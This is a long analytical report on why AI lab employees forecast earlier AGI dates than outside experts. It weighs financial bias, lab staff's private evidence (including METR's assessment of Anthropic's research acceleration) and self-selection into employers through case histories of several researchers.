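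Even this test is weakened by the forecasts of trading companies, which both import and export but also expected a strong yen. Ito argued that this fitted his explanation because the biggest of them earned slightly more from imports, 23.6 percent of revenue against 20 percent from exports. But he probably wouldn't have predicted a clear bias from such a small difference before seeing the data. Importers' forecasts also differed significantly from the average only at the one-month horizon.

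The bias was small compared with the error that everyone shared. The average company expected no change over six months, but the yen rose by 12 percent. Importers came closest of the three groups in the table, mostly because the market happened to move in their favor. A forecaster with a stake in the outcome can be more accurate than a neutral one, so accuracy does not prove honesty.

None of these precedents shows an effect large enough to explain the whole difference between lab leaders and other experts. Measured from 2026, the year 2050 is six times as far away as 2030. The central bankers' estimates were about twice the academics', and the gap in drug trials was smaller. Long-range forecasts leave more room for bias than trial data do, so the effect in AI could be bigger than in any of these fields, but nobody has measured it.

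### Scott Alexander's reply

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (October 2026) gives a detailed answer to people who say that AI companies exaggerate danger for profit. He considers three versions of the charge "clearly false": that companies talk about danger to make their products sound impressive, to distract people from present harms, or to win rules that shut out competitors. Alexander isn't neutral, since he helped write a well-known scenario for Daniel Kokotajlo's nonprofit, but his evidence is easy to check.

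He argues first that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried. He cites the 2024 round of the AI Impacts survey, which covered 1,580 conference authors, most of them academics. Over half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, and 72 percent wanted more priority for safety research. Yoshua Bengio and Hinton, who are both outside the industry, warn of catastrophe. Of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, only LeCun is unworried, and Alexander values his AI company at $3 billion.

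This is good evidence that worry about AI is not a marketing invention. It is much weaker evidence about timelines, because Alexander is answering a charge about risk and the survey question he quotes has no deadline. Shultz quotes an Anthropic researcher who also gave a figure of more than 10 percent, but for the next ten years. That answer implies much faster progress than the survey answer requires. The median timeline in the survey's previous round was 2047, much later than most lab leaders predict.

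Financial interests could also bias the AGI dates experts give, even when those experts are equally worried about AI. A professor and a chief executive might both put the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent and privately expect AGI in 2040. If the executive says 2030 to impress investors, a survey about risk will show that they agree but won't reveal the ten-year exaggeration.

The people who quit are more relevant to claims about the speed of AI progress. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although Alexander says this could have cost him $2 million in shares. OpenAI later dropped the threat, but Kokotajlo didn't know it would when he refused. He still forecasts very early dates, so his shares can't be what produced them, though his income now depends on a nonprofit focused on the danger of AI. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September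 2026 and probably gave up millions of dollars, though Bode points out that he had been there for only four months. These cases show that some insiders mean what they say, but not that insiders in general do, because a researcher who left quietly after deciding that AGI was decades away would not have made the news.

Alexander's other main argument is that the alleged plots would be "incredibly dumb". A company that only wanted to sell software would probably not tell its customers that the next version might kill them. Events in 2026 also give him some support. The warnings have encouraged Senator Bernie Sanders's campaign to ban the development of superintelligence, which would be a disaster for the labs. They haven't given the labs a protected market, since President Trump rejected calls for more regulation and said existing law was enough.

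People can still follow a foolish strategy, and a warning that fails with the president may succeed with investors. The bigger weakness in the argument is that interests can shape claims without any strategy. Ito's exporters had no plan to move the yen, and nobody has suggested that central bankers met to agree on their estimates. If lab staff lean towards early dates for similar reasons, they will do so sincerely, and showing that they are not plotting doesn't rule this out.

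## The case that lab staff see evidence others lack

Lab staff may also name early dates because they have evidence that would persuade academics too. If so, outsiders who saw that evidence should move towards the lab staff's view. In 2026 a few outsiders spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal records and did move that way, but not far enough to close a gap as wide as the one between 2030 and 2050.

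### What insiders can see

Staff at a frontier lab use new models before the public does. They also see how those models score on internal tests, how much work each researcher gets through and what their colleagues expect from the next training run.

Lab staff also see failures. A lab has little reason to publish a training method that produced nothing after three months of work, so outsiders mostly hear about the ideas that worked. Private evidence can therefore point towards slower progress as well as faster, and someone who has watched ten promising ideas fail may be more cautious than an academic who has read about the one that succeeded.

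Some of the internal figures that labs publish are striking. Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. But the amount of code is a poor measure of progress, because AI may write longer programs for the same job, and engineers now produce programs that nobody would have bothered to write before.

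People's impressions of their own speed are no better. In a 2025 trial, METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks on their own projects, and randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each task. The programmers took 19 percent longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. METR reported in early 2026 that newer models do speed programmers up, but it now considers that kind of trial unreliable. The 2025 result still shows that people who use a tool every day can be wrong about whether it helps.

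### How long labs keep models to themselves

No lab publishes a full record of when its staff began using each model, but some dates are public.

| Model | What the lab already had | When the public got it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4 | A trained model in August 2022 | March 2023 | About 7 months |
| Anthropic's first Claude | A trained model in summer 2022 | March 2023 | 7 to 9 months |
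| OpenAI's o3 | Test results, which it announced in December 2024 | April 2025 | At least 4 months |
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | A model that selected organisations could use from April 2026 | June 2026, as a model of the same class | At least 2 months |

These gaps are approximate. Labs keep adjusting a model after its main training, so the released version is better or safer than the one staff first tried. The last two gaps are minimums, because the labs had the models for some time before announcing them. Labs never release some models, so their staff may have used models that no outsider will ever test.

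A lead of two to nine months fits Hassabis's remark that the public gets nearly everything within a few months. A lead of that length can justify only a modest difference in timelines. When Kokotajlo and his colleagues revised their forecasts in early 2026, three months of unusually good public evidence moved their dates by a little over a year. At that rate, a six-month lead would justify dates two or three years earlier than an outsider's. Having a longer lead matters less than being able to notice that the pace of progress has changed.

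### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether the pace of AI R&D at Anthropic had changed, and how much of any change was due to AI. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked on it from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers, employee surveys and forecasts of a future model's results.

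Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could decline individual requests and remove anything non-public from the text, but METR alone controlled the methods and conclusions. METR's staff said the access exceeded their expectations. They didn't ask to try the unreleased models, so they relied on Anthropic's records of what those models could do. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its AI, mostly for analysing data.

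The main measure in the published version is Anthropic's own variant of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Analysis | Pace after October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
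| Same data under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment, including redacted evidence | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The confidence interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The much wider range in the second row comes from METR varying its assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. Most of those alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic may also have had a slow spell before late 2025, which would make the following year look unusually fast. The benchmarks also consist of well-specified tasks with clear answers. AP (2026) left out that qualification when it summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year before.

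Adding the latest unreleased models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic made one big jump with Claude Mythos and then returned to its old pace, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). The unreleased models make that hard to argue. Before METR's report, outsiders had only indirect signs of acceleration. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, noted that the revenue of leading AI companies had grown 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026, but he thought it was too early to tell.

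METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Its subjective estimate was that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the question. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Staff also described "signs of life" in AI's ability to do important parts of model training by itself, but METR judged that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions of that kind.

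### How much faster the researchers must be

Employees who answered informal Slack polls said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. It had already criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, framing and coarse questions (METR, 2026).

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but neither took part in the assessment nor saw the unredacted version, argues that a large number is plausible. In Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, she starts from the idea that a model's ability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. If compute is still growing at its old rate, better algorithms must account for the whole acceleration. Suppose the two used to contribute equally to one unit of progress a year. To reach two units, the contribution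 from algorithms must rise from 0.5 to 1.5, a threefold increase. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In the simple economic model that Cotra uses, labour and experiment compute matter equally, so output rises with the square root of each. With the same compute, doubling output takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine. Finding new ideas also gets harder as people use up the easy ones, so she settles on roughly ten times the labour.

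Her figure is close to the staff's 12, but each of her assumptions could be changed, and she calls the result very uncertain. The calculation does show how an engineer could be right to feel ten times faster while a benchmark score rises only twice as fast. It also shows how lab staff could exaggerate without meaning to, since they feel their own speed directly and learn only later how much it helped the company's models.

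### Outsiders who changed their minds

METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If Mowshowitz is right about METR, its staff moved towards the lab's view after seeing the lab's data, without changing employer or getting shares. This is the best evidence so far that access to private data explains some of the disagreement about acceleration.

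The evidence from METR isn't conclusive. METR is funded by donations and works on AI risk, so its staff are safety-funded researchers with interests of their own. One team member had discussed a job at Anthropic and declined an offer, though a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. No lab has invited a sceptical academic to spend eleven weeks with the same records, and one might have come to a different conclusion.

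Some of the evidence was already public. In September, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. Mowshowitz was surprised that anyone was surprised, because lab staff had been saying for some time that what they saw implied short timelines. But outsiders had good reason to discount warnings from people who own shares in AI companies, and METR's conclusion persuaded some outsiders partly because it came from someone else.

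### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions include key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). According to METR, Anthropic said the confidential details might help competitors speed up. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR said that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

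Redactions on this scale were new. Earlier in the year, METR had studied AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* lists no redactions important to its conclusions beyond those it marks in the text. But that study examined whether agents might escape control, and information about that is less useful to a competitor than a list of what speeds up research.

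Anthropic also cancelled part of the November assessment midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. In that part, METR had planned to check how the company divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer.

Anthropic's general defence is that it can't publish everything that bears on safety. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it mentions information that malicious actors could use and commercially sensitive facts about compute and training. It proposes to give outside evaluators deep access instead, and wants them to hold no equity in the company. Cotra had objected to this kind of arrangement a few weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She argued that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment, because the field has no settled methods for an auditor to apply.

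METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were significantly uncertain even after seeing all of it. Releasing the evidence would therefore have left outsiders better informed but not necessarily in agreement.

### Two versions of the August risk report

METR also compared Anthropic's private and public statements. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. In the confidential version, which Brinsa quotes, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said it was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the same document that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

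METR thought the public wording understated the acceleration, and that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling. According to Cotra, the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI plausibly explains the change. METR's reviewers agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Cotra reported that Anthropic told investors in an early November filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but she read METR's findings as a sign that the company had already crossed it.

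The private and public claims are both on record, so this is a rare chance to measure slant. The public claim was slanted slightly towards slower progress. It was consistent with the private estimate and left out only the uncertainty.

### Success rates on research tasks

A lab can also publish its own figures without giving outsiders access. In an invented example, a lab might report that its AI agents now finish, without help, 40 percent of research tasks that take a person an afternoon, up from 20 percent six months earlier.

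Success rates for the tasks that lab staff hand to AI agents would be more informative than a chief executive's date for AGI, because they would describe work already done. But they would cover only the tasks staff chose to hand over. If staff learned which tasks suit an agent, the rates would rise even if the agent didn't improve. If staff began handing over harder tasks, the rates would understate progress. An outsider couldn't separate these effects without results on a fixed set of tasks, which only the lab could provide.

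A researcher at the lab and a professor could also read the same figures in opposite ways. The researcher would see that the share of tasks the agents completed had doubled in six months, while the professor could point out that the agents still failed at most of them.

### What outsiders can infer

Someone who can't inspect the evidence can still learn from a trustworthy person who has. Suppose an economist thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Anthropic's progress has doubled. She expects METR to report a doubling 80 percent of the time if it happened, and 20 percent of the time if it didn't. After reading METR's conclusion, she should raise her estimate to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), or about 63 percent. The result depends heavily on the 20 percent, which is her guess about how easily a team inside a lab could be misled. The redacted evidence would have helped her check that guess.

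Selective disclosure is more damaging, because the reader doesn't know what the publisher left out. If a lab tracks ten independent measures of research speed and none has really changed, the best of the ten will typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above its normal level by luck alone. If the lab publishes only that measure, the public will wrongly conclude that research has sped up, even though the announcement is accurate. METR's assessment is less exposed to this problem than figures that a lab chooses and publishes itself, because METR based its conclusions on all the records it received and said where redactions had affected those conclusions.

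A lab's silence is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Outsiders can't assume that unpublished results are disappointing, because labs hide breakthroughs from competitors as well as failures from investors. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the August document moderately reassuring only on the assumption that the company wasn't "silently omitting the worst of it".

Even if outsiders accept METR's estimate, their forecasts would still be later than the lab leaders'. Suppose, as a crude simplification, that LEAP's median of 2050 assumes progress at the old pace, so that 24 years of work remain from 2026. Doubling the pace would cut that to 12 years and move the date to 2038. METR's lower figure of 1.3 gives 2044, and its upper figure of 3 gives 2034. Reaching AGI by 2030 would require six times the old pace.

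Someone can arrive at a 2030 timeline by assuming that the acceleration will cause further acceleration. Cotra writes that if it does, a naive extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic removed the details about bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the evidence that matters most for timelines.

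### The 2024 letter

Lab employees were complaining about withheld information well before METR's visit. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them signed anonymously. They wrote that AI companies held substantial non-public information about their systems' capabilities and risks, with only weak obligations to share it with governments and none to share it with the public.

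The signers said that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone but the companies. Ordinary whistleblower laws gave them little protection because those laws mostly cover people who report illegal acts, and much of what worried the signers was legal. They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism, to set up an anonymous channel to regulators and independent experts, to support open criticism, and not to punish staff who go public when other routes fail.

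If people who leave with doubts have to keep quiet while enthusiastic colleagues give interviews, the public hears a biased selection of insiders' views. The bias could also run the other way, since the letter's signers were worried about risks that may have seemed less urgent to the colleagues who stayed. The letter gives no timeline, so it is evidence that private information existed, but not that the information implied an early date.

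Some of this has changed. Shortly before the letter, OpenAI said it would release former staff from their non-disparagement terms. A California law in force since January 2026 protects some lab employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities. It also requires large developers to send the state summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments for models they use internally. But the law mainly protects staff who work on safety risks. An engineer who told the public that the next model is much better, or much worse, than people expect would still be breaking a confidentiality agreement.

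Employees have also become more willing to give their names, judging by the more than 1,300 who signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter in 2026. They had their employers' support, though, and disclosed no confidential facts.

### Does secret information improve forecasts?

Intelligence agencies offer a test of whether insiders forecast better. In the early 2010s, American intelligence staff with security clearances could draw on classified information when trading on an internal prediction market, where a contract's price served as the estimated probability of an event. At the same time, volunteers in Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project answered many of the same geopolitical questions using public sources. Seth Goldstein and three co-authors compared the two groups in *Assessing the Accuracy of Geopolitical Forecasts from the US Intelligence Community's Prediction Market* (2015).

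The volunteers' best combined forecast had an average squared error about a third lower than that of the analysts' market. Much of this advantage seems to have come from the way the project combined people's answers, though journalists and forecasting enthusiasts have often cited the result as proof that amateurs beat spies. The project's algorithm gave more weight to people with good records and then pushed the average closer to 0 or 100 percent. When volunteers traded on a prediction market of their own, they did only about as well as the analysts.

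Even in the fairer comparison, analysts with access to secrets did no better than volunteers without that access, which counts somewhat against the private-evidence explanation. Perhaps few of the analysts who traded had secrets relevant to a given question, since the market was open to cleared staff in general and trading was light. Most questions also concerned events a few months away that newspapers covered closely, so secret information had less to add.

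Lab staff may have an advantage over intelligence analysts, who try to discover what a foreign government will do. A lab researcher helps decide what her company will train next and can see the early results, which should help her forecast next year's benchmark scores. It is much less clear that this helps with forecasts for 2040, because the models and plans she knows about will be long out of date by then.

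## The case that people choose employers who share their beliefs

Lab researchers may have formed their views about AI's future before they took their jobs. If most did, sorting, in which people choose employers who share their beliefs, could explain much of the gap between the views of lab and university researchers. Several well-known people in AI spoke or wrote about its future before, during and after a job at a lab, so we can check whether their beliefs or their jobs came first. Two of them were forecasting rapid progress before they joined or founded a lab. The others initially focused mostly on AI's dangers and said little about how fast it would progress.

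### How large a gap sorting could produce

Suppose 1,000 researchers are qualified to work at a frontier lab, and 300 of them expect AGI by 2035. If 20 percent of those 300 join a lab and 5 percent of the other 700 do, the labs will employ 60 researchers who expect AGI by 2035 and 35 who don't. That means 63 percent of lab researchers will expect AGI by 2035, compared with 27 percent of the 905 researchers outside the labs. A survey would find this gap even though none of the 1,000 researchers changed their view.

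Anyone who knew the two joining rates could undo the effect, but nobody has measured the real ones. In the example, believers outnumber doubters inside the labs by about 1.7 to 1 and were four times as likely to join. Dividing 1.7 by 4 gives odds of 0.43 to 1, or 30 percent, the share of believers in the original 1,000. So an outsider may learn little more from agreement inside a lab than how common the belief was among the people who could have joined. The believers may still be right, since some of them may have joined because they had read the evidence well.

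Workplace influence, in which colleagues change one another's minds after they join, could produce the same 63 percent. If labs hired believers and doubters at equal rates, 30 percent of new staff would be believers, and just under half of the doubters would have to become believers later. They could do so without any secret information. A newcomer might hear confident people discuss published results every day, want their respect, and gradually stop meeting anyone who disagrees.

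A researcher's statements from before, during and after a job can help to tell these explanations apart. If she chose an employer who shared her beliefs, she will forecast early dates throughout. If her colleagues persuaded her, her dates will move earlier after she joins and probably stay early after she leaves, because she now believes them. If she was only saying what suited the company, her forecasts should return to later dates once she has no job or shares to protect. Private evidence would change her forecasts in much the same way as persuasion, so a career history can't separate those two.

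### Six careers

The table separates forecasts of speed from statements about danger. A dash means that the person's statement didn't cover the subject.

| Person and date | Position | Speed | Danger | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, 2009 | University researcher | Human-level AI most likely in 2025 | – | No AI company yet |
| Legg, 2011 | Co-founder of DeepMind | 50% chance by 2028 | AI is the century's biggest risk | Founder's shares |
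| Legg, 2025 | Google DeepMind | 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 | – | Senior post at Google |
| Dario Amodei, 2013 | Postdoc in biophysics | Human-like machine vision, maybe in 10 to 20 years | Doubts that learned systems are necessarily dangerous | None in AI |
| Amodei, 2017 | OpenAI researcher | – | Fears a race that neglects safety | Salary from what was then a nonprofit |
| Amodei, 2026 | Head of Anthropic | "Nobel-level" research within two years | Warns of catastrophe | Founder's shares |
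| Geoffrey Hinton, March 2023 | Part-time at Google | General-purpose AI in 20 years or less | Extinction is "not inconceivable" | Google pay |
| Hinton, May 2023 | Had just left Google | 5 to 20 years | Warns the public | Gave up Google pay |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, 2021 | Nonprofit researcher | Scenario of rapid progress up to 2026 | – | Nonprofit salary |
| Kokotajlo, 2023 | OpenAI | AI able to do nearly all remote jobs by about 2027 | – | About $2 million in shares |
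| Kokotajlo, 2026 | Head of a forecasting nonprofit | Automated coder by mid-2028 | About 80% chance that AI kills everyone | Income from the nonprofit |
| Jacob Coxon, 2026 | Had just left Anthropic | "Superhuman systems" soon | AI could kill everyone this decade | Gave up Anthropic shares, kept OpenAI shares |
| Yann LeCun, 2024 | Meta | "Several years if not a decade" | Not worried | Meta pay |
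| LeCun, 2026 | Head of his own AI company | Language models can't reach human level | Not worried | Founder's shares |

### Forecasts of speed

Legg's record is the best evidence for sorting. He published his forecast in December 2009, the year before he co-founded DeepMind, so neither his colleagues there nor the more than $500 million Google paid for the company in 2014 can have given it to him. *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009) gave 2025 as the most likely year for roughly human-level AI and 2028 as the mean of his forecast, with a 90 percent chance that it would come between 2018 and 2036. He wrote that he had been predicting 2025 for ten years. According to TIME, he first arrived at his estimate while working as a software engineer, after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. JD Supra notes that he still stood by 2028 in an October 2023 interview.

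In 2009, though, he also proposed an organisation that would back several AGI teams the way a venture capital firm backs start-ups, so he may already have hoped to raise money for the idea.

Legg's beliefs may have changed even though he has kept the same date. If his 2009 forecast followed a log-normal curve, which rises quickly and has a long tail of late dates, its median was about 2027. Human-level AI had not arrived by the end of 2025, and ruling out the years up to then would by itself have moved the median to about 2031. Since Legg stayed at 2028, something must have made him more optimistic in the meantime, perhaps public progress, what he saw inside DeepMind, or attachment to a prediction that had made him well known.

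Legg's definition of AGI may also have changed. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he now distinguishes minimal AGI, which can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, from full AGI, which also covers exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories. He expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. If he meant full AGI in 2009, his predicted date has slipped to between 2031 and 2034, about what a forecaster with no new information would predict.

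Legg also recognized the problem of sorting. In the comments under his 2009 post, Carl Shulman asked how he could be so confident when other people with similar knowledge disagreed. Legg replied that the few people he knew who followed neuroscience, AGI and computing trends gave roughly similar estimates, but he said there was "quite likely a selection bias" in whom he asked and in who bothers to study those subjects. Shulman pointed out that Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, disagreed very strongly. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* similarly describes participants in a poll at a 2009 AGI conference as "probably highly selected" for optimism about timing.

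Employers can also select people who share their beliefs. Legg told TIME that many people used to find his ideas "completely bonkers", and that he wanted to see how comfortable people were with thinking beyond the state of the art. If he looked for this in job applicants, DeepMind was choosing believers as well as attracting them. In 2009 he said that most AGI researchers he knew left the subject out of their papers because they feared academics would label them cranks. One of the PhD students in Field's interviews described much the same fear 16 years later.

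Kokotajlo forecast rapid AI progress under three employers. In August 2021, about a year before he joined OpenAI, he published a year-by-year scenario in which AI improved rapidly up to 2026. In November 2023, while he worked there, he, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil compared forecasts online of when AI could do 99 percent of fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo's median was about four years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40. Cotra then worked for Open Philanthropy, and Erdil worked for Epoch AI, a research group that Open Philanthropy funded. Two people who depended on the same donor therefore differed by 27 years, far more than the typical gap between professional groups in any survey. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and still expects automated coders soon, which is consistent with his having formed his beliefs before he joined.

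Hinton's case fits sorting less well. He had worked at Google for ten years when he told CBS in March 2023 that until recently he had expected general-purpose AI to take 20 to 50 years, and that he now thought it might take 20 or less. He left a few weeks later and soon revised his estimate to 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence". A decade at a frontier lab had not made him expect AGI soon, which counts against a strong effect of workplace influence. His view changed before he resigned, so the resignation can't have caused the change. Hinton said he left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this would affect Google, which suggests his job had made him more guarded about those dangers.

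LeCun, a sceptic, also chose work that fit his beliefs when he left Meta, whose strategy he disagreed with, to build an alternative to language models. But in October 2024, while still at Meta, he wrote that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and that this didn't conflict with Sam Altman's estimate of several thousand days. A decade from then is 2034, some 16 years before the LEAP panel's median. His timeline was closer to the lab leaders' than to the typical expert's, and he disagreed with the labs mostly about method.

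### Statements about danger

Amodei's early record on AI danger is less alarming than people sometimes suggest. On 27 October 2013 he and four other people debated the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published an edited transcript (MIRI 2014). Amodei was then a biophysics postdoc at Stanford with no job in technology, so, as Alexander argues, his interest in the subject came before he had any money at stake in it.

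Amodei spent much of the meeting disagreeing with Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's best-known researcher. Yudkowsky described an AI that learns to make people happy by making them smile, and ends up covering the universe with smiling faces. Amodei said that such an AI would have "a very brittle model of the world", and MIRI lists him among those who found this kind of failure implausible. He doubted that systems built from the statistical methods of the day would necessarily be dangerous, and suggested that an AI's safety might be correlated with whether it worked at all. But he accepted that a powerful AI could in principle pursue a worthless goal.

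Amodei came closest to a forecast when he guessed that someone, probably Google, would match human vision "maybe within 10 or 20 years". He gave no date for human-level AI. When Yudkowsky described a theory that everyone would take AI safety seriously once people agreed that AI was imminent, Amodei said he had proposed that theory too, which implies that he didn't think people saw AI as imminent then. The transcript shows that his concern predates his company, but not that he expected rapid progress. We can't tell from it whether the dates he has given recently came from evidence, colleagues or running a lab.

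None of the five participants worked at an AI company in 2013, but they later spread across the groups that surveys compare. Amodei went on to run a lab. Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student, became a professor at Berkeley. Holden Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy before he joined Anthropic, and Yudkowsky stayed at the institute. Steinhardt had made the clearest statement about AI speeding up AI research, saying that systems below human level would not have a huge effect on the development of later ones. Karnofsky said at the meeting that he often talked with Amodei and Steinhardt. Some of what looks like people choosing like-minded employers may therefore have begun with acquaintances persuading each other.

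In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei told an interviewer that he feared a race in which companies neglected safety. He later left with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021. Some of Anthropic's first employees therefore shared his views before the company existed, and the rest of the staff probably share them too.

Coxon's resignation shows how little a change of employer can reveal about belief. He posted his reasons on 8 September 2026, after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic (Huamani, 2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) reports that he had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, and left over the prospect of AI improving itself. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according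 to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). A survey taken the following week would have counted Hubinger as lab staff and Coxon as an outsider, although they agreed about the danger.

In his best-known sentence, Coxon wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could kill everyone before the decade is out. He is a useful witness because he had worked at two labs, and he was saying that staff mean what their leaders say. But "could" covers almost any probability, so someone who thinks there is a 5 percent chance of superintelligence by 2030 could agree with the sentence. He also described some workplace influence, telling Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead.

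### What people gave up

Mills reports that Anthropic's staff receive their first shares after six months, and Coxon left after four. He said he had nothing left to gain from raising the company's valuation. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but it isn't obvious which way they would bias him. They may gain value if investors think AI is advancing fast, and lose value if his warnings lead to strict regulation.

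Mills adds that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had worked there for years and presumably kept their shares. Someone who resigns may therefore have a new affiliation but the same financial interest, which a survey of current employers alone would miss.

The money that Kokotajlo and Coxon risked or lost is better evidence that they sincerely believed AI was dangerous than that they expected it to advance quickly, since a researcher could give up a fortune over a risk she expects in 2045. It also doesn't show how the two men came to their beliefs. Someone could resign over a belief formed during years among alarmed colleagues, or over one held before taking the job.

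People who leave labs also shape the groups that outsiders treat as independent. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a nonprofit that works on controlling AI, and METR began as a team inside it. METR's staff can still judge Anthropic's records fairly, but because their field recruits partly from the labs, their agreement with lab staff is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

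### Why six cases aren't enough

Only Legg and Kokotajlo clearly forecast rapid progress before they had a stake in a lab. Hinton changed his mind while employed at one, Amodei gave no date for human-level AI in his 2013 remarks, and the statements from Coxon and LeCun in this report were all made after they took their first lab jobs. Even if these six people were a random sample of lab researchers, the true share who forecast rapid progress before having a stake could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 78 percent.

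The best-known examples are far from random. Legg's old forecast is famous partly because it now looks plausible. Other readers of Kurzweil may have predicted human-level AI by 2010, but nobody interviews them about it. Journalists also choose which resignations to cover, and audiences choose which to share. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within about a day. Lichtenberg (2026) asked in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* why it spread so widely when many earlier warnings hadn't.

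Most people who leave AI labs presumably go for better pay, a new project or a quieter life, rather than over concerns about danger. The best evidence against sorting by belief would be someone who joined a lab expecting AGI by 2030, changed her mind and went back to a university, but she would have little reason to announce it.

To measure sorting properly, researchers would have to record the forecasts of both prominent and little-known people before they take a job and again afterwards. The surveys by AI Impacts, Field and the Forecasting Research Institute don't report how individuals' forecasts changed after they changed employers. LEAP comes closest to being able to show this, because it has surveyed the same experts since June 2025, and some of them have presumably changed jobs.

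## Whose forecasts have come true

A career history can show that someone's belief came before their job, but not that the belief was right. Comparing forecasts with outcomes can test whether it was, and can also give clues about why experts disagree. If lab staff have better information than outsiders, their forecasts should be more accurate. If money influences what they say, their errors should mostly lean in the direction that benefits them.

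Both the size and the direction of forecasters' misses matter, because a biased forecaster with good information can be more accurate than an unbiased one without it. Suppose a lab researcher's dates for a series of AI milestones are one year too early on average, with a standard deviation of one year, while an academic's dates are right on average but have a standard deviation of two years. The average squared error is the square of the average miss plus the square of the standard deviation, which is 1 + 1 = 2 for the lab researcher and 0 + 4 = 4 for the academic.

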